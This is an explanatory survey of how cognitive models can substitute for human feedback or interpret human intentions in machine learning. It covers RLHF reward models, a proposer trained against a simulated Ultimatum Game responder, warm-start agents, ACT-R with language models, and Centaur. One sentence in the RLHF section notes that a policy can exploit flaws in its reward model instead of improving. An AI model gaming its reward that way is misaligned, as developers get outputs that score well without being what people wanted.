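# Cognitive models as substitutes for human feedback and as interpreters of human intentions in machine learning

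## What is a cognitive model, and what could it do in training a machine?

A cognitive model is a computational account of how people perceive, remember, judge or decide. Given a situation and what a person wants and believes, it predicts what that person will do. Psychologists build these models to explain experiments. Machine learning researchers have proposed using a model's predictions in place of human reactions when training a machine requires more of them than anyone can collect. They have also proposed using a model to infer what people want from what they do and say, then giving the result to a machine as its objective. Both uses depend on the model being right about people, and even then the machine might still not do what people want.

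### Learning from people, and why they are scarce

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number, and adjusts so that actions that earn high numbers become more likely. The rule that produces the numbers is called the reward function. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions or outputs.

In chess, the reward function is easy to write because it can simply give a point for a win. It is harder to write for a household robot. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot that has to put things where its new owners like them and avoid whatever annoys them. They point out that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself, and that where the standard is taste,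 a true reward function may not exist.

The usual way round this is to ask people. Human feedback covers ratings, comparisons, corrections, choices and reactions, anything from people that a machine can learn from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns such feedback into a reward function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes three steps, which OpenAI established for language models with InstructGPT in 2022:

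1. Developers train a language model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their verdicts. This is a network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The higher the number, the more likely people are to prefer the answer.
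3. The policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well.

In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy drifts far from where it started. Without this penalty, the policy may exploit flaws in the reward model rather than improve, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book.

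People take part only in the first two steps, and a network replaces them in the third, so ordinary practice already depends on a substitute for human judgement. Lambert now treats RLHF as one component of a longer process, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check without a human judge. A human judge is still needed for things like a joke, a piece of advice or a lane change.

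Feedback of that kind is hard to get in quantity, most obviously because of its cost. Liu and colleagues note that written example answers are expensive and slow to collect, which is partly why developers ask for comparisons instead. Comparisons are also expensive, and Lambert reports that open research groups could not afford data budgets of roughly $100,000 to $1 million.

Delay is a separate problem. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) discusses systems that learn from their users while in service, such as an app that sends exercise reminders. Such an app starts with no data about its users and has to interrupt them many times before its reminders become useful. Old records are of limited help because they often don't show what would have happened if the app had acted differently.

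Some mistakes can also be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues consider settings where one wrong interaction may cause serious problems, and one of their projects is a driving assistant. Nobandegani (2023) likewise lists "potentially unsafe" among the drawbacks of training on people, along with expensive and time-consuming. People also differ in what feedback they can give. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) observe in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that an expert might demonstrate a task almost perfectly where a novice cannot, though the novice may still be able to evaluate someone else's attempt, given a suitable interface.

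In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) propose using a cognitive model as a proxy that supplies feedback in place of a person. They tried it on the Ultimatum Game, a bargaining task about splitting a sum of money.

### The main families of models

Anyone who wants to do this has to choose a model, because there is no standard one. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, write that they have to disappoint engineers who ask them for the latest model of human behaviour in a form they can plug in. Psychology instead has several families of models.

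Expected utility theory is the oldest of these models. In this theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the largest total. The theory is false as a description of people, and from the 1970s Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists documented how it fails.

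Researchers found that people use heuristics, which are shortcuts that replace the full calculation. For instance, a shopper might compare two phones on price alone. Heuristic models specify the shortcut, and the biases follow from it.

Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's formal revision of expected utility theory. It still values an option by a weighted sum over its possible outcomes, but it treats those outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses typically counting more than gains of the same size. It also adjusts the probabilities with a weighting function before using them in the sum.

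Resource-rational models account for the limited time and memory people have for thinking. In these models, people maximise utility minus a penalty for the computation used, so a shortcut can be the best strategy. Ho and Griffiths give the example of dwelling on extreme outcomes. If someone can consider only a few possibilities, this makes their estimate less erratic but also biases it.

Evidence accumulation models describe a decision as a process in which evidence for the options builds up over time until it reaches a threshold and the person commits. These models predict both which option a person chooses and how long the choice takes. Zhang and colleagues value this because researchers can use choices and times together to estimate hidden quantities, such as how much evidence someone requires before deciding.

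Cognitive architectures are broader than any of these. Each is a general framework of memory, perception and action in which researchers write models of many tasks. The best known is ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought – Rational), and another is Soar. Researchers have used ACT-R to simulate drivers staying in their lane and people searching through menus.

Ho and Griffiths judge a model by whether it is accurate, meaning that it predicts well what people do in the setting at hand, and generalisable, meaning that an engineer can apply it to settings nobody has studied yet. Historically, models that did better on one criterion have tended to do worse on the other. Expected utility theory generalises very well, because once someone has estimated the utilities, it yields a prediction for any new situation, but those predictions are often wrong. A catalogue of heuristics can be accurate for every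 case it covers, but an engineer may still not know which heuristic will apply in a new case.

More data makes machine learning more competitive with psychological models, but only in accuracy. In a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, entrants had 90 pairs of gambles to train on, and models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. When researchers later collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory. A mixture of the classic theories matched the network with far less data. Ho and Griffiths conclude that machine learning can improve such models but that psychological theory is still useful, since a network trained in one domain can perform poorly in a neighbouring one.

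### Forwards and in reverse

A cognitive model can be used forward, to predict behaviour or feedback from assumed goals and beliefs, or inversely, to infer the goals and beliefs that produced observed behaviour or feedback. Ho and Griffiths give the example of a person who wants a burger for lunch, believes there is a burger joint down the street, and so walks down the street. With some invented numbers, this example can illustrate both uses.

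Suppose a burger is worth 3 to her after subtracting the effort of the walk, and a salad from the canteen is worth 2. Strict expected utility theory predicts that she will choose the burger every day. People are not that consistent, so modellers commonly add noise by assuming Boltzmann rationality, which means that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

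P(option) = exp(value of option) / sum of exp(value) over all options

Here exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) about 7.4, so she goes for the burger with probability 20.1 / 27.5, or 73 per cent. Now let her believe that the burger joint is shut, so that the walk is worth 0 to her. The probability falls to about 12 per cent, although her taste in food has not changed. (Many versions multiply the values by a constant first. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows the better option wins nearly every time.)

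The inverse use infers her tastes from her choices. Suppose an observer who does not know her tastes thinks it equally likely that the burger is worth 3 and the salad 2, or the reverse. The observer then sees her walk to the burger joint. She would do that 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second, so the observer should now be 73 per cent confident that she prefers burgers. If she goes there three days running, and each day's choice is independent, that confidence should rise to 95 per cent.

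Beliefs also matter when inferring what someone wants from what she does. If she arrives to find the door locked, an observer who ignores her belief that it was open would have to conclude that she wanted to find it locked. People routinely avoid this mistake without using formulas. Ho and Griffiths review evidence that adults, children and even infants interpret others roughly as agents pursuing what they want with reasonable effort.

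### The cognitive model already inside RLHF

Replace the two lunches with two answers from a chatbot and the person with a labeller, someone paid to compare them. With only two options, Boltzmann rationality reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

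Here r is the score from the reward model. Scores of 3 and 2 again give 73 per cent, and so do scores of 103 and 102. We can therefore use comparisons to infer how far apart two answers' scores are, but not their absolute level, as Liu and colleagues stress.

Developers fit the reward model by making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. In practice, they minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each choice. When the reward model scores one answer a point higher than the other, this loss is about 0.31 if the labeller picked that answer and about 1.31 if the labeller picked the other. Training then raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

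This is the inverse use of a cognitive model, although few people who run RLHF would describe it that way. In this very simple model, the labeller has a hidden score for every answer and picks the higher-scoring one, with random errors that are more common when the scores are close. The model leaves out everything else about the labeller, including the effects of answer order, fatigue, and a confident tone that hides a mistake.

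Lindner and El-Assady argue that every method of learning from feedback needs some model of how people give it, and that the common choice is a person who is noisy but unbiased. They think this is plainly wrong and want models that vary with the individual and the context and change over time. They concede that the simple model is still used because it keeps the learning problem tractable. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF.

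Both views can be correct. Independent random errors tend to cancel as comparisons accumulate, and the formula handles them well. But if most labellers share an error, more data only reinforces it in the reward model. This is a reason to replace the formula with something richer, and some researchers have interpreted the same comparisons in terms of regret or prospect theory.

The reward model itself predicts human judgements, as a cognitive model does, but it is not a cognitive model because it offers no hypothesis about how people form those judgements. The psychological part of RLHF is the formula that links scores to choices. The network that produces the scores can have any internal workings, as long as its predictions are accurate.

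The same goes for a language model used as a judge. Developers give it instructions, a question and two answers, much as they would a human labeller. Lambert traces the practice to the cost of human preference data. He reprints a widely used prompt that instructs the judge not to let the length or order of the answers influence its verdict. That instruction may or may not work, but it doesn't explain why length would sway anyone.

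Suppose labellers skim answers and favour long ones because length looks like effort. A reward model fitted to their choices will give long answers high scores, and those scores won't distinguish what the labellers value from what merely impressed them. A cognitive model that accounted for the skimming could in principle make that distinction and predict what the same labellers would choose if they read properly. If it were wrong about the skimming, it would correct for a bias the labellers don't have.

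The distinction between cognitive models and models that only predict behavior is not always sharp. The neural networks trained on gambles predict choices without explaining them, unless researchers build a psychological theory into their structure. Researchers disagree about whether Centaur, a language model further trained on records of psychology experiments, is a cognitive model.

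## How can a machine learn from a cognitive model instead of from people?

To replace people in training, a cognitive model has to react to whatever the machine does. In a simple experiment by Nobandegani and colleagues, the machine offers the model a share of some money, and the model accepts or refuses.

### The Ultimatum Game and its simulated player

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer makes a single offer to a responder on how to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each takes the agreed share, and otherwise neither gets anything.

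Real responders often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the total, and proposers mostly offer about half. Standard game theory instead predicts that a responder will accept any offer above zero, because something is better than nothing.

The researchers trained a program to play the proposer and used a cognitive model as the responder. The model is called sample-based expected utility, and Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz applied it to this game in *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game* (2020). It assumes that a responder arrives with an expectation, in the form of a range of likely offers around some average, and compares the actual offer with it. The responder accepts if the following estimate is positive:

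estimated average of [u(offer) − u(expectation)]

Here u is the responder's utility function. The expectation is a reference point, as in prospect theory, so an offer below it feels like a loss even though the responder would still gain money by accepting.

The responder doesn't compute this average exactly. The model assumes that people call a few possible outcomes to mind and average over those, a method statisticians call importance sampling. Some outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants, and the estimate then gives those outcomes less weight to compensate. If p(o) is the true probability of outcome o and s is the number of samples, the chance q(o) of thinking of that outcome is

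q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o)| × √[(1 + |u(o)|√s) / (|u(o)|√s)]

Outcomes with a large utility, good or bad, come to mind too often. Recalling them this often is the best way to keep the error of the estimate small when samples are few, so the model counts as resource-rational.

In most of their simulations, the researchers assume that the responder draws only one sample. The correcting weight then cancels out, so the estimate is the utility of the one outcome that came to mind. The responder accepts if that outcome was a gain and refuses if it was a loss.

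*Emotions in Games* (Lizotte, Nobandegani and Shultz, 2021) represents a responder's mood by its effect on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. In its utility function, a gain of x is worth x^0.85 and a loss of x is worth −λx^0.95, where λ sets the strength of loss aversion. The paper sets λ to 1 for a happy responder, 2 for neutral, 3 for sad, 4 for angry and 5 for disgusted.

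A simplified example with invented expectations shows what λ does. Suppose the responder is offered 40 out of 100 and had thought 30 and 50 equally likely. The offer is then either 10 better than expected or 10 worse. When λ is 1, the formula above gives a 45 per cent chance that the gain comes to mind, so the responder accepts 45 per cent of the time. When λ is 2, the loss gets more weight and acceptance falls to 29 per cent, and when λ is 5 it falls to 14 per cent. An offer of 60 exceeds both expectations, so the responder accepts it at any value of λ, and so in any mood.

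### How well the simulated player matches people

The 2020 paper compares the responder with three sets of human data. In one experiment, people first saw a chart of a proposer's earlier offers, which averaged about 4 euros for some participants and about 7 for others. People who expect low offers accept them more readily, and the model reproduces this. The rank correlation between the model and the human data was 1 in all four conditions, but any model whose acceptance rate rose steadily with the size of the offer would have scored the same, because a rank correlation only compares orderings.

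The second data set comes from games in which several responders compete for one offer. People accept lower offers when they have rivals. The model reproduces this because its simulated responders expect the lower offers that proposers make in such games.

Time pressure is a harder test because the human data include thresholds. People with 10 seconds to decide accepted every offer above 45 per cent of the total, while people with 100 seconds accepted every offer above 15 per cent. Nobandegani and colleagues represent extra time as extra samples. With one sample their model gives the same 45 per cent, but with 100 samples the threshold falls only to about 22 per cent, so the model gets the direction of the change right but underestimates its size.

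Two studies of mood fit the model, but they too support the direction of its predicted effects better than the size. In *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* (Liu, Chai and Yu, 2016), inducing disgust, sadness, anger or fear unrelated to the game made people reject more unfair offers. In *Influences of State and Trait Affect on Behavior, Feedback-Related Negativity, and P3b* (Riepl, Mussel and colleagues, 2016), people accepted more very unfair offers after a short film clip had made them happy.

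The exact values of λ are much less certain. Lizotte and colleagues ranked disgust above anger and anger above sadness to account for experiments that others had already run, and they call this ranking tentative. Liu, Chai and Yu concluded that all the negative emotions had similar effects. The 2020 version of the model, which described ordinary responders, had no extra loss aversion, the setting that the 2021 version gives happy people. Lizotte and colleagues reply that their results depend only on the order of the values. That is a fair defence when the aim is to explain which mood leads to more rejections, but a machine that learns from the model needs the actual rejection rates.

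A lasting temperament may also affect decisions differently from a passing mood. *I'm Worth More than That* found that people with more positive general dispositions rejected more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.48. Simulating generally cheerful people by lowering their loss aversion would wrongly predict that they reject fewer.

### The learning loop

The proposer starts out knowing nothing about responders. It learns by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The possible offers run from 0 to 100 per cent of the total in steps of ten, which makes eleven. The loop works as follows:

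1. For each offer, the proposer keeps a count of acceptances and a count of rejections. All the counts start at zero.
2. At the start of a round, it draws a guess at each offer's acceptance rate from a Beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. The two counts, each plus one, determine the curve's shape.
3. It multiplies each guess by the utility of the money it would keep.
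4. It makes the offer with the highest product.
5. The simulated responder accepts or refuses. The proposer adds one to the matching count for that offer and starts the next round.

In symbols, with T for the total, a for the offer, S and F for the two counts and β for the guess, the score of an offer is

score(a) = u(T − a) × β(a), where β(a) is a draw from Beta(S(a) + 1, F(a) + 1)

The random draw in step 2 makes the proposer explore. Before the proposer has tried an offer, it treats every acceptance rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it eventually draws a high guess for an untried offer and tries it. After nine acceptances and one rejection, the guesses centre on 0.83. After 90 acceptances and 10 rejections, they centre on 0.89 and vary much less. The proposer gradually stops trying offers with poor records.

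Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten such proposers against a neutral responder for 10,000 rounds each. On average, the proposers settled on offering half. In two further experiments of 100,000 rounds, proposers settled on offering 60 per cent to a responder in a negative mood and 40 per cent to one in a positive mood.

### Why the proposer becomes fair

The proposer's payoffs explain all three results. An offer's average payoff is the share the proposer keeps multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts. The researchers don't report the model's acceptance rates, so the rates below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

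| Responder's mood | Offer | Share kept | Acceptance rate (invented) | Average share earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Neutral | 50% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Positive | 40% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Negative | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Negative | 60% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

With a neutral responder, the proposer loses more from the extra rejections at 40 per cent than it gains by keeping a larger share, so it offers half. With a responder in a good mood, an equal split can't earn more than 0.50 even if the responder always accepts, so the proposer keeps more. With a responder in a bad mood, it pays to give up another tenth of the money to avoid rejection. (The proposer actually scores utility instead of cash, but converting these numbers doesn't change which offer wins.)

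The proposer therefore makes the "fair" offer because it pays best, and drops it when fairness stops being profitable, as happens with a cheerful responder. The model compares an offer with what the responder expected, not with an equal split, although the researchers describe the neutral responder as averse to inequality. They stress in their 2020 paper that the rejections can come from pure self-interest. If responders expected 30 per cent, they would accept less, and the same loop would probably teach the proposer to offer less.

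The proposers adapt to emotions only indirectly, through the responder's acceptances and rejections. In their 2023 workshop paper, Nobandegani and colleagues describe a person's displayed emotions as implicit feedback, meaning feedback that people give without intending to rate anything. But the proposer isn't told the responder's mood, and it keeps only one pair of counts for each offer. The researchers trained separate proposers against responders with different fixed moods, and each proposer learned what worked on its own responder. A proposer that met an angry person after a happy one would have to learn again from rejections. To respond to the mood itself, it would need a way to detect the mood and a separate set of counts for each one.

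The offer of 60 per cent is the result most likely to be an artefact of the model. It beats an equal split under the proposer's scoring rule only if a responder in a bad mood rejects at least about one equal split in six. In *I'm Worth More than That*, people rejected 55 per cent of unfair offers but only 2 per cent of fair ones. That study didn't test the effect of inducing a bad mood, so it isn't conclusive. But Lizotte and colleagues themselves note that passing moods mainly affect responses to offers below 40 per cent, so a proposer who offered 60 per cent to a sad or angry person might be giving away money unnecessarily.

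No human took part in either the training or the test. The experiment shows that a standard learning algorithm can find the best reply to this model. One reason to simulate people is that 100,000 rounds, at half a minute each, would take one person more than 800 hours. The experiment doesn't measure how much human feedback the method saves, because it didn't train a comparable proposer on people or test the finished proposers with people.

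### Training an agent before it meets its users

Zhang and colleagues propose using the cognitive model only for the first part of training, so that an agent starts with a reasonable policy and then continues to learn from its real users. They call this a warm start. At first, a simulated user determines both the rewards and what happens after each of the agent's actions. Once the policy works on the simulated user, developers can release it to real ones.

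The first example is the exercise app from a separate study, *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*. The app may send only a limited number of notifications. The researchers had a large record of people's runs, but it didn't include the circumstances in which people had decided not to run, or what effect a notification would have had.

Zhang and colleagues filled these gaps with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model in which a person's state at one moment affects the probabilities of their states at the next. The network combined the running data with psychological theories of memory and decision-making. The researchers reported that an agent trained on it could time its notifications to influence behaviour more than agents that ignored the user's context, but they had not yet finished the user studies meant to validate the method.

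The gaps in the record also mean the result deserves less confidence. The agent's main task is to learn when a notification works, but the record had no data on that, so the agent had to learn it from a part of the simulator based on theory.

The second example is a driving assistant that helps people stay in their lane. It should intervene only when the driver is distracted, because intervening at other times takes control away from someone who doesn't need help. Zhang and colleagues planned to have an ACT-R model drive on a simulated highway with occasional distractions. They would use the resulting data to train the assistant and compare learning algorithms, then test the assistant on people in a driving simulator. The project was still under way when they described it, so it provides no evidence that the method works.

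They add two caveats. The first is that cognitive models usually simulate an average person, while many applications need to suit a particular one. Developers can measure the real user and adjust the model's parameters to match, or let the agent keep learning after release. Zhang and colleagues think an agent prepared for the average user is still much better than one that starts from nothing. That seems likely for users near the average. Someone with unusual habits might be better served by an agent that starts from nothing, and Zhang and colleagues offer no data on such users.

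Nobandegani and colleagues are more optimistic about individuals, arguing that cognitive models make personalised training possible because they can represent differences between people, including their emotional states. The two positions are compatible. A model with a setting for loss aversion can simulate many kinds of people, but finding the setting that fits a particular user still takes data from that user.

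The second caveat is that the agent's performance is limited by the validity of the cognitive model. If the simulated driver recovers from distraction faster than real drivers do, the assistant will learn to wait too long. The problem gets worse when the agent changes the people it deals with. Someone who receives a notification every evening may come to ignore it or depend on it, and the model needs further assumptions to capture either effect. Zhang and colleagues recommend using models that researchers have already tested against human behaviour, and stating any untested assumptions. They also see an advantage in this dependence on the model, because trying the trained agent on real users tests the cognitive model too.

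### Using a model to stretch a small amount of human data

Other projects supplement human data with data from a cognitive model. Nobandegani and colleagues review several. Trafton and colleagues (2020) used an extension of ACT-R to generate artificial records of people doing a supervisory control task, in which a person oversees automated equipment. A neural network trained on the artificial records predicted people's actions better than a classifier trained only on the small set of real ones.

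Bourgin and colleagues (2019) similarly used a cognitive model to help a neural network predict how people choose between gambles. They first trained the network on choices generated by BEAST, a psychological model of such decisions. This gave it a good starting point for learning from real choices, and it became the most accurate predictor at the time. The method is like a warm start, except that the network is used to predict people instead of acting on them.

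A cognitive model can also supply extra inputs to a machine learning system, without generating any artificial behaviour. Sense and colleagues (2022) used a model of human memory to compute timing-related quantities, then gave these to an ordinary machine learning method. This improved its predictions, especially when training data were scarce. *Modeled Cognitive Feedback to Calibrate Uncertainty for Interactive Learning* proposes a related use for systems whose incoming data gradually stop resembling their training data. Users take time to react to mistakes, so the paper suggests supplementing their reactions with features from a cognitive model to help the system estimate how reliable its output is.

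Simulated people can help a machine interpret real ones. *Inverting Cognitive Models with Machine Learning to Infer Preferences from Fixations* uses a cognitive model to simulate people looking back and forth between foods before choosing one. The researchers set the value each simulated person puts on each food, so they can use the simulations to train a neural network to infer values from eye movements. This gives them far more training examples than they could collect from volunteers.

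These projects are easier to check than the Ultimatum Game experiment. They predict what people do, so researchers can hold back some human data and compare the predictions with it. The Ultimatum Game experiment trains an agent to act, and old records are a poorer check on that because they may not contain anyone's response to the actions the agent learns to take.

Zhang and colleagues mention that researchers have used simulated menu searches to train reinforcement learning agents. The simulated person can instead be a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, as Carroll and colleagues (2019) showed with Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves did significantly worse with the imitated human than agents that had trained with it, so even this kind of simulated partner can matter a great deal. Unlike a cognitive model, an imitating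 network needs recordings of the task before it can begin. Language models trained on human choices extend the imitation approach.

### Cognitive architectures that guide language models

Some researchers have tried to connect cognitive architectures to language models, either by training the language model on the architecture's output or by adding that output to its prompts. *LLM-ACTR*, by Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, uses the first method. Its task is a factory decision in which a manager must shorten production time in one of two sections, pre-assembly or assembly. The better choice is the one that increases defects less.

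They first wrote an ACT-R model of the manager, called VSM-ACTR 2.0. It can decide in the manner of a novice, an intermediate or an expert. The novice follows a hunch that assembly is always a good place to save time, while the expert works through the figures systematically. Each strategy consists of rules, and each rule has a utility that changes with experience:

new utility = old utility + α × (reward − old utility)

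In one recorded run, α was 0.2 and the novice's rule had a utility of 3. The decision was inefficient, so the rule received a reward of −2.2, which includes a small deduction for elapsed time. Its utility fell to 3 + 0.2 × (−2.2 − 3), or 1.96. The model chooses among competing rules by the formula for Boltzmann rationality, so as the novice's rules lose utility, it chooses the expert's more often. After 15 or 16 decisions, it usually behaves like an expert.

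Wu and colleagues passed two things from this ACT-R model to Llama-2 7B, an openly available language model with about seven billion parameters. The first was a summary of how the ACT-R model reasons. They converted each step in the step-by-step records of 240 simulated managers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compressed the lists and averaged them into one long vector. They added this vector to the activations in an early layer of Llama, where it could influence all the later processing. The second was the simulated managers' decisions, about 2,000 in total, which they used as the correct answers when training Llama further.

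Wu and colleagues tested their system on problems the language model hadn't seen, using the same kind of loss that developers use to fit a reward model, where lower is better. The trained system had a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.904 for the original Llama. They conclude that their system represents human decision-making better than the language model alone.

The scores support only the much smaller claim that the trained system did slightly better than a coin flip and the original did worse. The trained system's score of 0.65 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 52 per cent, and the original's 0.904 to about 40 per cent. Guessing by coin flip scores 0.69. More importantly, the "correct" answers were the decisions of the ACT-R model. Llama learned something about how VSM-ACTR decides, but the test didn't measure whether factory managers decide the same way.

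The reasoning summary also contributed little. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama on the decisions alone, its scores were more variable but only slightly lower. They suggest that padding the records to equal length may have blurred the summary. For now, most of the improvement comes from ordinary training on examples, and a simpler source of decisions could also have supplied those examples.

The second route leaves the language model unchanged. In *What am I?*, Sievers, Russwinkel and Möller built a guessing game for Pepper, a humanoid robot whose lines came from GPT-4o. A person thinks of a profession, and the robot tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. After each exchange, GPT-4o also lists keywords for the kind of job it predicts. The program sends the last two keywords to an ACT-R model, which stores them as a linked pair in its memory.

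If the robot makes several wrong guesses in a row, the ACT-R model follows the links back to a more general keyword. The program then adds that keyword to GPT-4o's instructions, with a note that its guesses are going in the wrong direction. In one game, the robot kept guessing office jobs with computers. After a hint, it went back to "office", tried finance and eventually reached the right answer, a marketing specialist.

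The researchers tried 16 professions, once with the ACT-R model and once without. The robot guessed all 16 with the model but only 11 without it, getting stuck repeating the same questions on the other five. If the hints made no difference, the chance that the same version would do better in all five cases where the results differed is one in 16, so the result is promising but could easily be luck. Sievers and colleagues say they need more trials, especially as GPT-4o varied its questions from game to game even at its most predictable setting.

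It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from psychology. The ACT-R model in this system tracks the robot's own guesses and repeats an earlier one to GPT-4o, which already receives the whole conversation each time. It doesn't predict anything about the human player. A few lines of ordinary code that repeated an early keyword after several wrong guesses might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't compare the two.

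## Can a model trained on records of human choices stand in for people?

Someone had to write a theory for each simulated responder, driver and factory manager. Another way to build a proxy, which needs no theory, is to train a network on records of people's choices to predict the next one. Which approach predicts better has depended largely on how much data was available.

### Theory against data

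Most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. In the 2015 competition, entrants received 11 numbers describing the payoffs and probabilities in each pair of gambles and predicted what share of people would pick each one. There were only 90 pairs to learn from, and the winner, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), used no machine learning. It assumes that people are sensitive to expected values but also imagine possible outcomes in a partly biased way.

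Ho and Griffiths report that when a later competition supplied 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories. Some entrants combined the two. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes seven such hybrids from the 2018 competition, all of which gave a learning algorithm both psychological insights and the predictions of behavioural models as inputs.

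Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, ran the largest experiment on risky choice up to that time, the one with more than 10,000 pairs. They also found a way to compare old theories and neural networks on equal terms. A classic theory fixes the form of a calculation but leaves some of the curves in it open, and a network can learn those curves from data:

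expected utility theory: P(gamble) ∝ exp(Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ))

prospect theory: P(gamble) ∝ exp(Σ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a possible outcome, pᵢ is its probability, u is the utility function and π is the function that adjusts probabilities. The network learns only u under expected utility theory, and both u and π under prospect theory. The least constrained version does not use this formula and takes both gambles as input together, so the appeal of one can depend on the other.

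A network with fewer constraints can fit people's choices better, but it takes more data to train, which is why the mixture of classic theories needed so much less than the unconstrained network. Few developers have 10,000 recorded situations of the kind they care about, so theory is still useful to most of them.

The same approach works when the outcome depends on another player. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and their network predicted those decisions better than the leading theories did. They studied only initial play, though, and a model standing in for people in a long training run would also have to predict how people change with experience.

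### A theory as a head start

In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin and colleagues trained their network on choices generated by BEAST before training it on real ones. They call the result of the first stage a cognitive model prior. In statistics, a prior is what someone assumes before seeing the data.

BEAST can produce a prediction for any gamble, so the first stage can use as many training examples as needed. The network is then trained on human choices to correct BEAST's errors, which takes far fewer choices than training a network from scratch. But the network will tend to keep BEAST's errors on kinds of gambles that the human data don't cover.

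*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes hybrids built on BEAST as state of the art on the largest available sets of numerically described gambles. But all these models predict only one kind of decision.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to predict many kinds of human decision with a single model, Centaur. It is a behavioural foundation model, meaning a large language model further trained on records of human behaviour to predict that behaviour. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

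The records come from Psych-101, a data set of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each participant's session is rewritten as text. In a category-learning experiment, for example, the text describes a small white triangle, records that the participant pressed R and then gives the correct category. The experiments cover memory, learning, planning and several kinds of decision.

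During training, only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so Centaur learned to predict what people did, not the wording of the instructions. The researchers kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. This took about five days on one chip.

Centaur was tested on a tenth of the participants, whose data had been held back from training. At each choice, it received the session up to that point and gave a probability for each possible response. The score was again the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual response. The table converts these scores back into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that each model gave to the actual response.

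| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar kind of task, with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the specialised models in every experiment but one. Part of that lead may come from the researchers fitting each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur can pick up an individual's habits from earlier in the session.

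The second test used the two-step task, in which participants make two linked choices to find treasure. The training data included a version with spaceships, which the test replaced with magic carpets. The third test added a third option to a task in which people choose repeatedly between two sources of reward with unknown payoffs. The researchers had fitted the specialised model to the two-option version, and with three options it scored little better than the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

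Centaur's result on logical reasoning is much weaker than the comparison with Llama makes it look. The questions were based on the American law school admission test. If they kept that test's usual five options, random guessing would score 20 per cent, slightly better than Centaur.

A proxy must also work when no real person is present, which is harder than predicting a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. It has to base each reply on its own previous replies, so small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three experiments. In one, it earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people, within the three-point margin they had set for calling the two equivalent. In the two-step task, its simulated sessions reproduced the range of strategies that people use, not just the average. In the third, people had tried to predict the moves of human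 and artificial players in economic games. Like them, Centaur predicted the human moves well (64 per cent) and the artificial ones badly (35 per cent).

These are good results for a proxy, although three laboratory tasks are a small sample. Psych-101 also has a strong bias towards educated people in rich Western countries, and it lacks information on individual differences such as personality, so a developer can't expect the training data to help Centaur simulate an anxious 70-year-old, for example. When the study appeared, its first author, Marcel Binz, said that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community" (Whalen, *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*). The team also planned to quadruple the training data, and its newer data set, Psych-201, is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101.

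### A model of thinking, or only of behaviour?

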